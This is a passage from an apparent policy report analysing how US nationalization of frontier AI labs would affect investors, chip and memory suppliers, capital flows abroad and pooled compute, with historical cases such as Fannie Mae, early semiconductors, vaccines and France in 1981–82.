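Expected subsidy explains investors' reactions to the government's stakes in mineral companies well, and in Intel fairly well, but it is a poor guide to how they would react to stakes in frontier labs. Washington guaranteed MP Materials a price and sales, whereas it took sales away from Anthropic. A lab could get support like MP's if the government promised to buy compute or guaranteed the lab's leases, and investors would probably then welcome a state shareholder.

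The 2025 and 2026 events are reasonable evidence about how investors react to minority stakes and short periods of state direction, but none of them was a takeover. The stakes were mostly passive and no larger than about 15%, and the companies agreed to them. The export order that shut off Anthropic's best models ended in under three weeks. Equity investors kept supplying money in both cases, and Anthropic raised almost $120 billion within six months of the order.

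Prices look very different when the state does take control. In September 2008 the government put the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac under federal control and took the right to buy almost 80% of each, though both kept operating. On the next trading day Fannie's shares fell about 90% and Freddie's more than 80%, but their bonds gained because the government now backed their debts. Both companies were close to failure, so a healthy lab's shareholders should do much better in a takeover.

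## How a single state buyer would affect chip and memory makers

Nationalizing AI labs would affect chip supply mainly through the factories that companies are planning now. TSMC makes most AI processors. SK hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Their main AI customers are Nvidia, other chip designers and the largest cloud companies. A state that controlled enough of the final demand could come close to being a single buyer, or monopsony.

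### Why factories come years before sales

Micron broke ground on a new factory in Idaho in September 2022 and expects it to start production in mid-2027. Its chief operating officer said in The Business Times' *Micron’s AI-fueled revenue forecast blows past estimates, backlog swells* (2026) that new plants then need a few more quarters before they have much effect on the market. TSMC moves faster at sites where it already has plants, but the Tainan factory it added to its plans this year will not produce chips until the first half of 2028.

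A memory maker pays for most of a factory's building and equipment before the first sale. After that, it will run the factory at any price that covers materials, power and staff, so prices can fall very far when customers cut their orders. SK hynix lost 7.7 trillion won on its operations in 2023, after phone and computer makers cut their orders. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, it made 83.3 trillion won, or about $62 billion, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029* (2026).

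Having many competing customers reduces this danger, because another buyer can take the chips if one leaves. A firm commitment from one customer also reduces it, if the factory's owner trusts the customer to keep it.

### How a single buyer can shrink or expand supply

Suppose a memory stack costs $60 to make, of which $40 is its share of the factory and $20 is running cost. If the state is the only buyer and has not agreed on a price in advance, it can wait until the factory is built and then offer $25. The supplier loses less by accepting than by closing, but a supplier that expects this will not build. Economists call this hold-up. Data center owners face the same commitment problem, except that they risk seizure rather than a low price. If another buyer would pay $50, the state has to match that, and the supplier loses $10 a stack instead of $35. If others would pay $60 or more, the state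 can no longer force the supplier to take a loss.

A single buyer may also gain by ordering less. Suppose buyers value each memory stack at $80, while the price that suppliers need starts at $20 and rises by $10 for each extra million stacks a year. Competing buyers would bid the price up to $80 and get 6 million stacks a year. Each extra order would raise the price a single buyer pays for all its stacks, so it would gain most by buying 3 million at $50. A government that wanted as much compute as possible would not do this, but officials might if Congress judged them on price.

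A price fixed before construction has the opposite effect. Suppose there is a one-in-three chance that demand for the $60 stack collapses and its price falls to the $20 running cost. The supplier then needs $80 a stack when demand holds up to cover the factory's cost on average. A buyer that guarantees to pay for the output even if demand collapses can get the same factory built by paying $60 a stack.

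The US government can't easily give such guarantees. Its contracts normally let it cancel for its own convenience, paying for work already done but not for lost profits. Congress approves most funding one year at a time, and multi-year weapons contracts generally last no more than five years. Congress could exempt a national AI company from these rules, but suppliers would have to trust later Congresses to keep the exemption.

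### How customers reserve capacity now

Private customers made very large commitments of this kind in 2026.

| Company | Investment | Commitments |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC | $60–64 billion in 2026 | None disclosed; it says spending will follow customer demand |
| SK hynix | "Significantly" more in 2027 than in 2026 | 14 customers, over half of capacity in 2027 and 2028 |
| Samsung | 76.8 trillion won ($57.5 billion) on chips in 2026 | 10 large customers, with 10 more in negotiation |
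| Micron | About $27 billion planned for its 2026 financial year | 26 agreements, about $150 billion of contracted revenue |
| Nvidia | Buys from factories instead of owning them | Has promised suppliers $390 billion |

The TSMC figures come from *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (Focus Taiwan, 2026), and the SK hynix figures come from the company's results statement (SK hynix, 2026). Samsung aims to have 60% to 70% of its 2030 capacity under long-term contracts and has already sold all the HBM it will make in 2027, according to *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상"* (Kwon, 2026). Samsung's investment figure comes from *Samsung sees AI memory demand outstripping supply, raising cost concerns* (Mathur, 2026).

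Micron has disclosed the most about its terms. Its agreements typically last five years and are take-or-pay, meaning customers must pay for the agreed volume even if they don't take it. Fortune (2026) lists four hyperscalers and nine smaller automotive suppliers among the first 16 customers. Those 16 agreements covered about a fifth of Micron's output of DRAM, the main working memory in computers, according to Earnings Whispers. Some agreements set a floor and a ceiling price, others fix the price, and some fix only the volume. MarketBeat's *Micron Technology Sees Tighter Memory Supply Through 2028, Plans Buyback Restart* (2026) reports that even at the floor prices, Micron's margins are higher than at its past peaks.

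Customers also put up money. In June, Micron had $100 billion of minimum enforceable revenue, backed by $18 billion of cash deposits and $4 billion of bank letters of credit (Ansari and Garg, 2026, *Micron postQ*). By the end of September, it had $32 billion of such backing for about $150 billion of minimum revenue. To reserve $100 billion of memory on similar terms, a state buyer would have to put up about $21 billion at the start, mostly in cash, and would get the deposits back only late in the contract.

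Memory makers do not need cheap state loans to build. SK hynix will return about 100 trillion won to its shareholders for 2026, while the investment plan it described in July was for a little over 40 trillion. It says its DRAM and HBM are effectively sold out through 2029, and it could clearly afford to build faster. The Korea Herald's *SK hynix rejects peak fears after record quarter* (2026) explains that the company will add capacity in phases, as customers confirm their demand. A guaranteed state order would therefore be worth much more to these companies than a cheap loan.

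Nvidia's purchase commitments to suppliers rose from $119 billion to $390 billion in six months, mainly because it signed multi-year memory deals, and $203 billion of the total falls due in the financial year that starts in February 2027 (Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026)). Nvidia expects a gross margin of 72% to 73% that year. If purchased components made up its entire cost of sales, $203 billion would be enough for roughly $740 billion of sales. Nvidia has also paid for dedicated capacity further down the supply chain, and the capacity reserved for it at Kinsus, which makes the boards that chips sit on, will grow more than 3.5-fold, according to Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn* (2026).

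If the state took over OpenAI and Anthropic, these contracts would stay in force, because the buyers are Nvidia and the hyperscalers. Nvidia would have to keep taking memory and processors through 2027 even if its own customers cut back. But Zavier Wong, a market analyst at eToro, expects chipmakers to be hurt quickly if the biggest buyers slow their spending, for instance because labs slow the development of new models (The Straits Times, *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter*, 2026). He is probably right about share prices and new orders, but the contracts should keep deliveries going for a year or two.

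Supply in 2028 and later is more exposed to a takeover. Construction will take up almost half of Micron's capital spending in its 2027 financial year, up from a third, so that it has buildings to equip as customers need them. A takeover that worried Micron could leave those buildings partly empty. It would also affect orders for chipmaking machines. ASML, the largest maker of these machines, says customers already want to order for 2029 and 2030 (The Business Times' *TSMC posts 6th straight quarter of record profit* (2026)).

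### Early chips, vaccines and shells

When the American chip industry began, the US government was almost its only buyer. The Air Force chose integrated circuits for its Minuteman II missile in 1962, and NASA chose them for the Apollo guidance computer. John Tilton's 1971 study of the semiconductor industry covers the years that followed.

| Year | US production, $ million | Bought by the government | Average price |
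|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 4 | 100% | $50.00 |
| 1964 | 41 | 85% | $18.50 |
| 1966 | 148 | 53% | $5.05 |
| 1968 | 312 | 37% | $2.33 |

The government's purchases rose from $4 million to about $115 million a year while its share of the market fell by almost two-thirds. It paid high prices at first, and it often required a second manufacturer for the same part so that it would not depend on one supplier. The companies kept the right to sell to anyone. Fairchild, one of the two leading makers, cut some prices below its own cost in 1964 to win civilian customers. The prospect of those customers probably explains much of the investment, so the case is evidence for a state buying early and generously alongside a private market, and much weaker evidence about a state that has closed that market.

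Vaccines are the clearest test of a price fixed in advance. Drug companies had little reason to build capacity for poor countries, because a few aid agencies did most of the buying and could push the price down once a plant was running. In 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion to companies that would supply a pneumococcal vaccine. Each company's share of the fund depended on how many doses a year it promised to supply for ten years. GSK and Pfizer each promised 30 million doses a year out of a target of 200 million, which earned each of them 15% of the fund, or $225 million. The fund paid them by raising the price of early doses to $7, and later doses cost at most $3.50. The average over ten years works out to about $4.25 a dose.

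By 2020 the program had reached more than 150 million children. Michael Kremer, an economist who helped design it, and two colleagues found that the vaccine spread through poor countries faster than a rotavirus vaccine that had no such commitment. This is one comparison between vaccines that also differ in other ways, so it cannot show how much capacity the commitment added.

The United States made a similar promise in July 2020, when it agreed to pay Pfizer and BioNTech $1.95 billion for 100 million doses of their COVID-19 vaccine if regulators authorized it. It ordered from several other companies too, since nobody knew which vaccines would work. It also paid $628 million to reserve factory space at Emergent BioSolutions, whose Baltimore plant then spoiled up to 15 million doses of another company's vaccine. A buyer that reserves capacity can therefore end up paying for a factory that works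 badly, which is also a serious risk with new chip processes.

Governments also tried to get out of their promises once the emergency had passed. Poland could pay for the Covid vaccine doses it had ordered through the European Union, but in 2022 it refused to take or pay for any more of them, and Pfizer sued. A memory maker that signed a five-year contract with a national AI project would face the same risk if voters lost interest in the project.

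Artillery shells show how slowly suppliers respond after a state buyer has let an industry run down. The United States made about 14,000 large shells a month when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. The Army set a target of 100,000 a month and spent billions of dollars on plants, but output was only about 40,000 a month in 2025. Output was also limited because the country had made no TNT since 1986. In Germany, the arms maker Rheinmetall started a new shell factory in February 2024, after the government had promised long-term orders, and opened it about 18 months later. The promise of sales was enough to get Rheinmetall to pay for the factory itself, and it seems to be enough for memory makers too.

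### What the Defense Production Act can order

The Defense Production Act, which officials threatened to use against Anthropic in February, would let the government get chips before other buyers. The government can give an order a priority rating, which requires an American supplier to accept the order and fill it ahead of its other business. Suppliers must pass the rating on to their own American suppliers. The president can also allocate scarce materials and factory capacity among users.

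These powers have limits that matter for investment. A company may refuse a rated order if the buyer will not meet its regular prices and terms, so the Act is a poor tool for lowering prices. The government also cannot use these powers to force a company to build a factory. A separate part of the Act lets the government pay for new capacity with loans, grants and purchase commitments, but Congress has to provide the money.

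Giving one buyer priority also doesn't add supply by itself. In December 2020 the biotechnology company Horizon ran short of its drug for thyroid eye disease because its contract manufacturer had to make COVID-19 vaccines first. A rated order for a national training run would similarly delay other buyers' data centers, and frequent orders would give those buyers a reason to arrange supply abroad.

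The Defense Production Act does not bind TSMC's plants in Taiwan or the memory plants in South Korea. Washington has arrangements with several allied governments under which foreign companies voluntarily agree to put its defense orders first. Washington has more power over Nvidia, an American company. A rated order under the Act could make Nvidia deliver its Taiwanese-made chips to the government before anyone else, but it could not make TSMC produce more of them.

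American plants will matter more as new ones open. Micron's two Idaho factories should start up in mid-2027 and mid-2028, TSMC plans to begin production at its second Arizona plant in the third quarter of 2027, and Samsung has started moving equipment into a factory in Texas. TSMC plans to spend a total of $265 billion in Arizona. Aggressive use of the Act could make foreign companies reconsider later stages of such plans, since the government could issue orders to a plant in Arizona but not to one in Taiwan.

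Washington can also use export controls. Factories in Taiwan and South Korea rely on American chipmaking tools and software, and in 2020 the US government used that dependence to stop TSMC from making chips for the Chinese company Huawei. Such rules can cut a supplier off from other customers, but they cannot force it to sell to the state. If a government used them to get cheaper chips, it would bring back the hold-up problem, because what protects a supplier is the price other buyers would pay.

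### How much of the demand the state would control

Even after a large takeover, many other buyers would remain. The table uses Nvidia's latest sales and Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025, and its ranges are as uncertain as those estimates.

| The state controls | Share of AI compute demand | Who would still be buying |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI only | 10–15% | Every other lab and cloud customer |
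| OpenAI and Anthropic | 15–20% | Google, Meta, xAI, other cloud customers, foreign buyers |
| All five leading labs | 40–50% | Other cloud customers, advertising systems, foreign buyers |
| The labs and the hyperscalers' data centers | More than half | Smaller cloud companies, industrial companies, foreign buyers |

Hyperscalers bought $60.1 billion, or 56%, of the $107.6 billion of data center products that Nvidia sold in its latest quarter. Smaller cloud companies and industrial customers bought the rest. Sales to that group grew 195% in a year, compared with 71% for the hyperscalers. Memory makers have more kinds of customers, since they also sell to phone and car makers. The Chinese companies Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are reportedly seeking long-term memory contracts with the Korean suppliers, some of them through 2035.

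If the state took over OpenAI and Anthropic and kept up their growth, its share of new compute would rise. At the growth rates that Epoch AI expected for 2026, the two labs would take 30% to 40% of the compute added in 2027 and 40% to 53% in 2028. A state that took over the labs in 2028 would have far more power over prices than one that did so in 2026, and suppliers would have more reason to fear it.

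The current shortage protects suppliers more than contracts do. SK hynix says HBM demand is double what it can supply (The Business Times' *SK Hynix unveils US$75 billion shareholder return plan after posting record profit* (2026)). If OpenAI and Anthropic accounted for 30% of that demand and their share disappeared, the company would still have orders for 1.4 times its output. The real margin is probably smaller, because customers tend to ask for more than they need in a shortage, and some of the remaining orders come from cloud companies that plan to sell the labs' models.

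The yearly cost formula gives a rough estimate of the effect on later factories. Suppose a factory costs 25% of its value a year to hold, and its owners see a 10% yearly chance that a state buyer will cancel. If the state accounts for 30% of demand and a cancellation destroys 30% of the factory's value, the yearly cost rises by 3 percentage points, and suppliers build about 11% less at an elasticity of 1. If the state accounts for 80% of demand and a cancellation destroys 80% of the value, they build about 24% less. In memory, the loss from a given fall in demand could be larger, as SK hynix found in 2023.

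Much would also depend on what the state ordered. Many customers want standard memory and Nvidia's processors, so another buyer could take a canceled order. If a national project chose its own processor and had memory makers customize HBM to fit it, no one else would buy the finished parts. TSMC could switch its production lines to other designs, but it would probably want payment in advance for any chips that only the state could use.

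## Where private AI capital would go

Investors who stopped funding a nationalized lab could put their money into other AI projects, at home or abroad, or take it out of AI altogether. How they divided it would decide whether the world ended up with less compute or about the same amount under different owners.

### Who holds the capital now

After Anthropic's November share sale, Amazon held 14.7% of its stock and Google 13.7%, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO* (2026). The seven founders owned about 10%, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). Buyers in the public sale bought less than a tenth of the stock.

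Some of this money comes back to the investor. Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut* (2026) notes that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are at once Anthropic's investors, customers, distributors and competitors. Suppose Nvidia buys $100 of a lab's shares and the lab spends it on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia gets its cash back and gives up chips that cost about $27 to make. If the lab closed, Nvidia would have only about $27 more to invest elsewhere.

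State funds from the Gulf and Asia are prominent investors, but they supply less money than their prominence suggests. MGX, the Abu Dhabi firm that co-led rounds at both OpenAI and Anthropic, raised a $49 billion fund from investors in the Gulf, North America, Asia and Europe (The National's *Abu Dhabi's AI investment firm MGX raises $49bn for new fund* (2026)). It plans to spend around $10 billion a year, enough to pay for about ten weeks of OpenAI's compute in 2026 (NDTV's *OpenAI, Anthropic Backer Raises $49 Billion AI Fund* (2026)). State investors across the Middle East and North Africa put $102 billion into all kinds of assets in the first nine months of the year, with 45% going to the United States and almost 30% to technology (Khaleej Times' *UAE's Mubadala leads as Mena SWFs spend Dh374 billion despite US-Iran war* (2026)). At that pace, they would invest about $41 billion a year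 in technology worldwide, or a twentieth of the hyperscalers' capex.

Investors can sell Anthropic's listed shares in seconds, but this takes no cash out of the company because other investors buy them. Fear of nationalization would instead reduce how much Anthropic raises the next time it sells new shares. OpenAI's investors would find it harder to sell because its shares are not publicly traded. Hyperscalers can move money most easily, by not placing their next order once existing commitments allow it.

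State funds can redirect new money, but much of their wealth is in property, companies and infrastructure (Eurasia Review's *The Gulf's Two-Track Strategy*). The war between the United States and Iran has also strained Gulf budgets. Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the UAE may struggle to keep pledges of about $4 trillion to the United States, according to a Peterson Institute study summarized in Madhyamam's *Iran war puts 3 Gulf nations under economic strain* (2026). Saudi Arabia's main fund had already cut the foreign share of its investments from 30% to 20% in six years. Gulf money could therefore leave American AI even without nationalization. It could also stay for political reasons, since the Trump administration has used tariffs to enforce such pledges. Singapore's GIC plans to keep its Anthropic stake (EconoTimes' *GIC Plans to Stay Invested in Anthropic After Nasdaq IPO* (2026)).

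### The size of each destination

| Destination | Current size | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| US cloud and chip projects not taken over | $560–660 billion a year | Hyperscalers' 2026 capex, minus the estimated part for OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Application, open-weight and other AI companies | About $200 billion in six months | Funds raised worldwide, minus OpenAI's and Anthropic's rounds |
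| The Gulf | More than $100 billion | Large AI building projects under way, over several years |
| Europe | Up to 3 gigawatts, perhaps $135 billion | Planned French campuses, if completed |
| Assets outside AI | About $70 billion in nine months from Middle Eastern and North African state funds alone | Their investments outside technology |

The first figure is too high for AI alone because it includes warehouses and other ordinary spending. But it leaves out smaller cloud companies and SpaceX, which owns xAI, rents out compute and raised $75 billion in its June listing, according to CBS News. The second figure is Dealroom's count of $416.6 billion for the first half of 2026, reported by NDTV, minus $217 billion for the two labs' rounds. Such counts vary widely. Dealroom's worldwide total for 2025 was a little over $200 billion, while *Sovereign by necessity* cites a Stanford figure of $285.9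 billion for the United States alone.

Companies outside the United States and China could not quickly absorb what OpenAI and Anthropic spend. *Sovereign by necessity* reports that those two countries control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier systems, leaving about 10% for everyone else. Epoch AI estimates that the two labs used 15% to 20% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so hosting their work elsewhere would take more compute than all other countries have. The two estimates use different definitions, but the gap is large.

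France has the largest plan in Europe. MGX, Nvidia, the French state bank Bpifrance and the French lab Mistral first announced a 1.4-gigawatt campus near Paris. Later sites could bring the venture to 3 gigawatts, and Mistral would get priority access (Varghese, 2026, *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain*). The full 3 gigawatts would cost about $135 billion, assuming about $45 billion a gigawatt. That is roughly the cost per gigawatt, at the Ohio campus, of Nvidia's equipment and the part of the buildings that Nvidia guarantees.

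Saudi Arabia's state-controlled AI company, Humain, is also aiming for 3 gigawatts by 2030, and Qatar's national AI company has a $20 billion partnership with Brookfield, according to Blake (2026), in *Saudi Aramco Buys $2.6B Stake in HUMAIN*. Investors who left the United States to escape state ownership would therefore often co-own their new projects with a government. Kalash adds that India may take a stake in Sarvam AI, one of its leading AI companies, in return for public support.

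Only assets outside AI could absorb an unlimited amount of capital. A hyperscaler can pay dividends or buy back its shares, and a lender can buy Treasury bonds instead of data center debt. But buying out a lab would add little to the money available for other investments. If the government borrowed the money to buy OpenAI, investors as a group would lend the Treasury as much as OpenAI's shareholders received, leaving them no extra money for other projects.

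### What limits a move

The United States tightened its chip export rules on November 19, 2026. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that enforces the rules, said the aim was to stop restricted countries from getting around them by renting chips in third countries. Suppliers now need a license to ship advanced chips to any data center that will provide more than a set amount of computing to companies based in China or other restricted countries. The limit equals only about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, so displaced American capital could not easily pay for a large Chinese lab's compute in a third country.

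Elsewhere the rule often depends on who owns the data center. Advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil also need a license, but American-headquartered companies are exempt if the supplier reports the shipments (Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026)). Amazon could expand in Singapore without a license, while a new Singaporean lab staffed by former OpenAI researchers would need one. Shipments to the UAE need a license unless everyone involved has prior approval (Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026)). Allied countries face no ban, so Europe and Japan are the easiest places to go (Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026)).

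A government that had nationalized its labs could tighten chip export rules to keep rivals from growing abroad. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed denying the most advanced chips to countries without internationally certified AI regulation. His aim was to improve safety, but the same rule would also rule out most of the places where displaced capital might go.

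Power is scarce in the United States, and public opposition to local data centers rose 12 points in four months this year, according to a survey that *Sovereign by necessity* cites. France has electricity to spare. It exported 89 terawatt-hours more than it imported in 2024, and 3 gigawatts of data centers running constantly would use about 26 terawatt-hours a year.

The Gulf has energy too, but data centers there are at risk from war. Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centers in the UAE this year and damaged another in Bahrain, where Amazon still could not restore service by September. EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that building has continued despite a sharp rise in insurance costs, and that the UAE may spread its planned 5-gigawatt campus across the country. An investor choosing between Texas and Abu Dhabi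 would have to weigh the risk of a government takeover in Texas against the risk of an attack in Abu Dhabi.

Researchers could leave an American lab more easily than its data centers could be moved. The number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has already fallen 89% since 2017, with an 80% drop in 2025 alone, according to the same Stanford report. But export law can restrict researchers too, because it can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export. The June order against Anthropic covered the company's own foreign employees until the Commerce Department exempted them on June 26. A government could use that power to stop researchers from taking a lab's methods abroad, though it could not easily stop them from resigning.

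The United States does not generally limit how much money Americans can move abroad, but it has before. In 1963 it began taxing its residents' purchases of foreign securities, and much of the business of issuing dollar bonds for foreign borrowers moved from New York to London. Existing rules already restrict American investment in Chinese AI. A wider ban on investing abroad would also make the foreign investors that the labs rely on worry about whether they could get their own money out.

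### Capital flight from France, 1981–82

France is the best-known case of a rich democracy that nationalized much of its industry while investors could still move money abroad. François Mitterrand won the presidency on May 10, 1981, after promising to nationalize large industrial groups and most of the remaining private banks. On the first trading day after the election, before he had taken office, so many investors wanted to sell that dealers could not set a price for most shares. By mid-June the Paris market had lost roughly a quarter of its value. The Bank of France spent billions of dollars of its reserves to support the franc and raised short-term interest rates above 20%.

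The new government tightened exchange controls on its first day, May 21. Importers could no longer freely buy foreign currency in advance, and companies had to finance most of their investment abroad by borrowing in foreign currency. The government also brought back the *devise-titre*, a separate currency market for buying foreign securities. A French resident who wanted American shares had to buy the dollars from another resident who had just sold foreign securities. Residents as a group therefore could not increase their foreign holdings through this market, and a rush to move money abroad raised the price of those dollars without increasing the outflow.

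Foreigners could still sell their French shares and take the money home. Companies also found ways around the controls, such as bringing export earnings back late or paying import bills early. In October 1981, before the state took over the bank Paribas, friendly foreign shareholders gained control of its Swiss and Belgian businesses. An AI lab with overseas offices could likewise try to put part of its business out of the state's reach.

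France's nationalization law passed in February 1982 and covered five large industrial groups, nearly forty banks and two financial holding companies. The Constitutional Council, which reviews laws, had rejected the first compensation formula as too low, so the government raised the price and paid shareholders in bonds. The franc remained under pressure. The government devalued it in October 1981, June 1982 and March 1983, by which time it had lost 23% of its official value against the German mark. In March 1983 the government also limited French tourists to spending 2,000 francs a year abroad.

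Nationalization was only one cause of the capital flight from France. French inflation was more than 13% in 1981, about twice the German rate, and the government was raising spending and planning a wealth tax. Anyone who swapped francs for marks before the first devaluation and back after the third got 30% more francs, before interest, regardless of how French industry did. Much of Europe was also in recession, so weak investment in France during these years is poor evidence of what the takeovers did. Nobody knows how much money left, because people who moved it illegally had reason to hide it.

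Investors returned fairly soon, once policy changed. Paris share prices rose by more than half in 1983, under the same president, after the government cut its deficit and dropped its more radical plans. When a conservative government sold Paribas to the public in 1987, about 3.8 million people bought shares. The controls probably gave the government time, but they did not save the franc.

### Less compute, or the same compute elsewhere

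Suppose a takeover drives *X* dollars a year of private money out of the labs. Let *a* be the share that moves to other compute in the same country and *b* the share that moves to compute abroad. Then

loss of compute spending in the world = *X*(1 − *a* − *b*), and loss in the country = *X*(1 − *a*).

If $100 billion a year leaves AI labs, with half going to other American data centers and a fifth going abroad, the United States loses $50 billion of compute spending a year and the world loses $30 billion. A politician worried about national security might care most about the American loss, while someone who wants AI to advance more slowly might care most about the global one. Reports that investors have left a lab don't show the size of either loss. The studies of oil exploration near borders and of Chinese start-ups after the 2021 crackdown have the same limitation, because both partly measure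 investment that moved elsewhere.

In the first year or two, *a* + *b* would probably be close to 1 for chips, because chips are currently scarce and other buyers would take most of what the labs gave up. After that, the loss would depend on whether chip makers built fewer factories. A takeover could therefore look harmless at first even if it eventually caused a large shortfall.

A shift of compute to other labs can hurt the state's pooled project even if the world total does not change. If Google, xAI or a foreign lab bought the chips that OpenAI would have used, the project would face stronger rivals.

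### Which destination gains under each form

| Form | Likely to gain most | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Minority stake | The labs themselves, because little money leaves | Observed at other companies; inference for labs |
| Takeover with products kept | Private US labs and cloud companies that the state leaves alone | Inference |
| Takeover with products ended | Application and open-weight companies, and the clouds that run their models | Inference |
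| Takeover including data centers | Assets outside AI, then data centers in allied countries | Inference, with some support from France |
| State direction without ownership | US rivals if the order covers one lab; foreign and open-weight labs if it covers all | Inference, with some support from the June order |

Dolan notes in *Automatic for the people?* that Intel's value had quintupled since the government took its stake in August 2025. The AI boom lifted most chip companies over that period, so the stake does not explain the whole rise, but it did not drive investors away. A lab that gave up a 5% stake would probably keep its investors too.

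If the state bought OpenAI and Anthropic but kept selling their products, investors who wanted a share in frontier AI could still buy Alphabet, Meta or SpaceX. They would do so only if they believed the state would not take those companies' labs too. If it took all five leading labs, application companies would be the nearest substitute, and some of those would depend on models that the state now sold.

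If nationalized labs stopped selling their products, customers as well as investors would have to go elsewhere. Open-weight models could serve many of these customers, since any cloud company can run one without the developer's permission, but they are not yet full substitutes. In July, British and American government testers found Moonshot's Kimi K3, a leading Chinese open-weight model, well behind the best closed models on cyber tasks (*Sovereign by necessity*). Companies offering replacements would need compute to run them, so much of the private spending on data centers would probably continue.

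Seizing data centers would push the most money out of AI, because it would frighten the owners of every other site. Money that left France in 1981 appears to have gone largely into foreign currency and securities. The simplest equivalent now would be dividends, buybacks and bonds. Some companies would build in Europe or Japan instead, but power connections and construction would take years.

State direction could raise investment abroad even if it reduced investment at home. After the June order, the French president warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight. *Sovereign by necessity* compares their position to that of countries relying on GPS. The United States could deny other countries its GPS signal, so Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems. Governments paid for those systems, and they might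 have to pay for much of any new AI capacity too, since private investors would earn little from duplicating a service that usually works. Whoever paid, the world's total compute could rise while the American share fell.

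## Projections of pooled compute against lost investment

A government that merged the labs would control their combined chips almost at once, while displaced private investors would take years to build rivals. Researchers have estimated how large a merged project could be and, separately, what would be lost if compute grew more slowly. Together, these estimates give a rough date when the merged project would fall behind where private labs would have been without the merger.

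### A national project at Apollo's scale

In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) calculated for Epoch AI what the US government could build if it merged private AI compute and spent the same share of gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything the country produces in a year) as went to NASA at the peak of the Apollo moon program. That share was about 0.8%, equal to about $244 billion in 2025. They concluded that such a project could finish a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP (arithmetic operations) by the end of 2027. That is 400 times larger than the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, which took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (Epoch AI).

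One estimate assumes spending of $244 billion a year for three years, a fifth of it on things other than hardware, and chips that give 30% more computing per dollar each year. Running all of those chips for 100 days at 40% of their theoretical speed gives about 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. A second estimate, extrapolated from Nvidia's sales to American companies, is 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, and the headline figure lies between the two.

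The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, less than the new gas-fired capacity that developers planned to add in 2027. Berg and Ho suggested that the government could use the Defense Production Act to prioritize its orders for power equipment and to requisition nearby power plants. Requisitioning plants would need a new law, because the Act no longer authorizes it.

The project would bring forward a training run that private labs might have managed anyway. In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* projected enough chips for a run of about 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030, with a range of 1 × 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰, even with several labs sharing the supply. Berg and Ho estimate that a national project would gain around two years.

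Berg and Ho wanted to study physical limits, so they assumed ample investment and political support. They did not estimate how much private money a merger would drive away. They also left out the effect of so much extra demand on chip prices.

The hyperscalers now plan to spend about $800 billion on capex in 2026, more than the $732 billion the national project would have spent in three years. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that investment in American data centers, hardware and networking reached 1.4% of GDP in the first quarter of 2026, twice its earlier share and well above Apollo's peak. The figure may include some ordinary business computers, because Epoch AI counts all computer spending above the 2015–2022 trend.

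If a takeover drove away the $140 billion to $240 billion that hyperscalers are spending this year on capacity for OpenAI and Anthropic, an Apollo-sized budget would do little more than replace that money.

### How large the pooling gain would be

Berg and Ho estimated that consolidation, without a larger budget or faster power construction, would give the largest project 4 to 5 times as much compute. They equated this with about a year of progress. Epoch AI's later estimates of each lab's compute allow a rough check.

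On those estimates, merging OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2025 would have given 1.6 times OpenAI's compute. Anthropic has been catching up, and the two labs' spending this autumn suggests closer to 1.8 times. DeepMind had between 1 million and 2.5 million H100 equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. The next table adds xAI's 650,000 and assumes 1 million for Meta's lab, a little under half of what Meta owned.

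| What the state merges | Compute relative to the largest lab |
|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic | 1.6–1.8 times |
| All five leading labs | 2.7–3.6 times |
| All five, with serving chips moved to training | 4.1–5.3 times |
| All AI compute in the United States | 5.3–7 times |

The gain from merging the five labs is smallest if DeepMind is at the top of its range, because the pool is then compared with a larger lab. The third row applies Anthropic's first-half ratio of 1.5 to every lab. The last row assumes that the United States hosts three-quarters of the world's running AI compute. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that share in a dataset covering 10% to 20% of global capacity.

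To reach a gain of 4.5, the state would therefore have to end the labs' products or also take computing from the hyperscalers, and these forms of takeover put the most capex at risk. A state that bought only OpenAI and Anthropic and kept selling their products would gain much less compute, but would probably lose less investment.

Pooled compute would not necessarily go into one larger training run. Pilz and colleagues found that the biggest company supercomputers consistently had about ten times the performance that the largest training runs needed. A single lab could therefore train a much larger model today by diverting compute from experiments and customers. Labs presumably hold back because they need experiments to learn what is worth training, so the gain from pooling is better understood as more compute for research as a whole.

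### When the lead would run out

Let *P* be the pooling gain, which the first section called *m*. Let *G* be the number of times a private lab's compute would multiply each year without a takeover, and *S* the same for the state project. If the largest lab has one unit of compute today, it would have *G*^*t* after *t* years, while the pooled project would have *P* × *S*^*t*. The two are equal when

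*G*^*t* = *P* × *S*^*t*.

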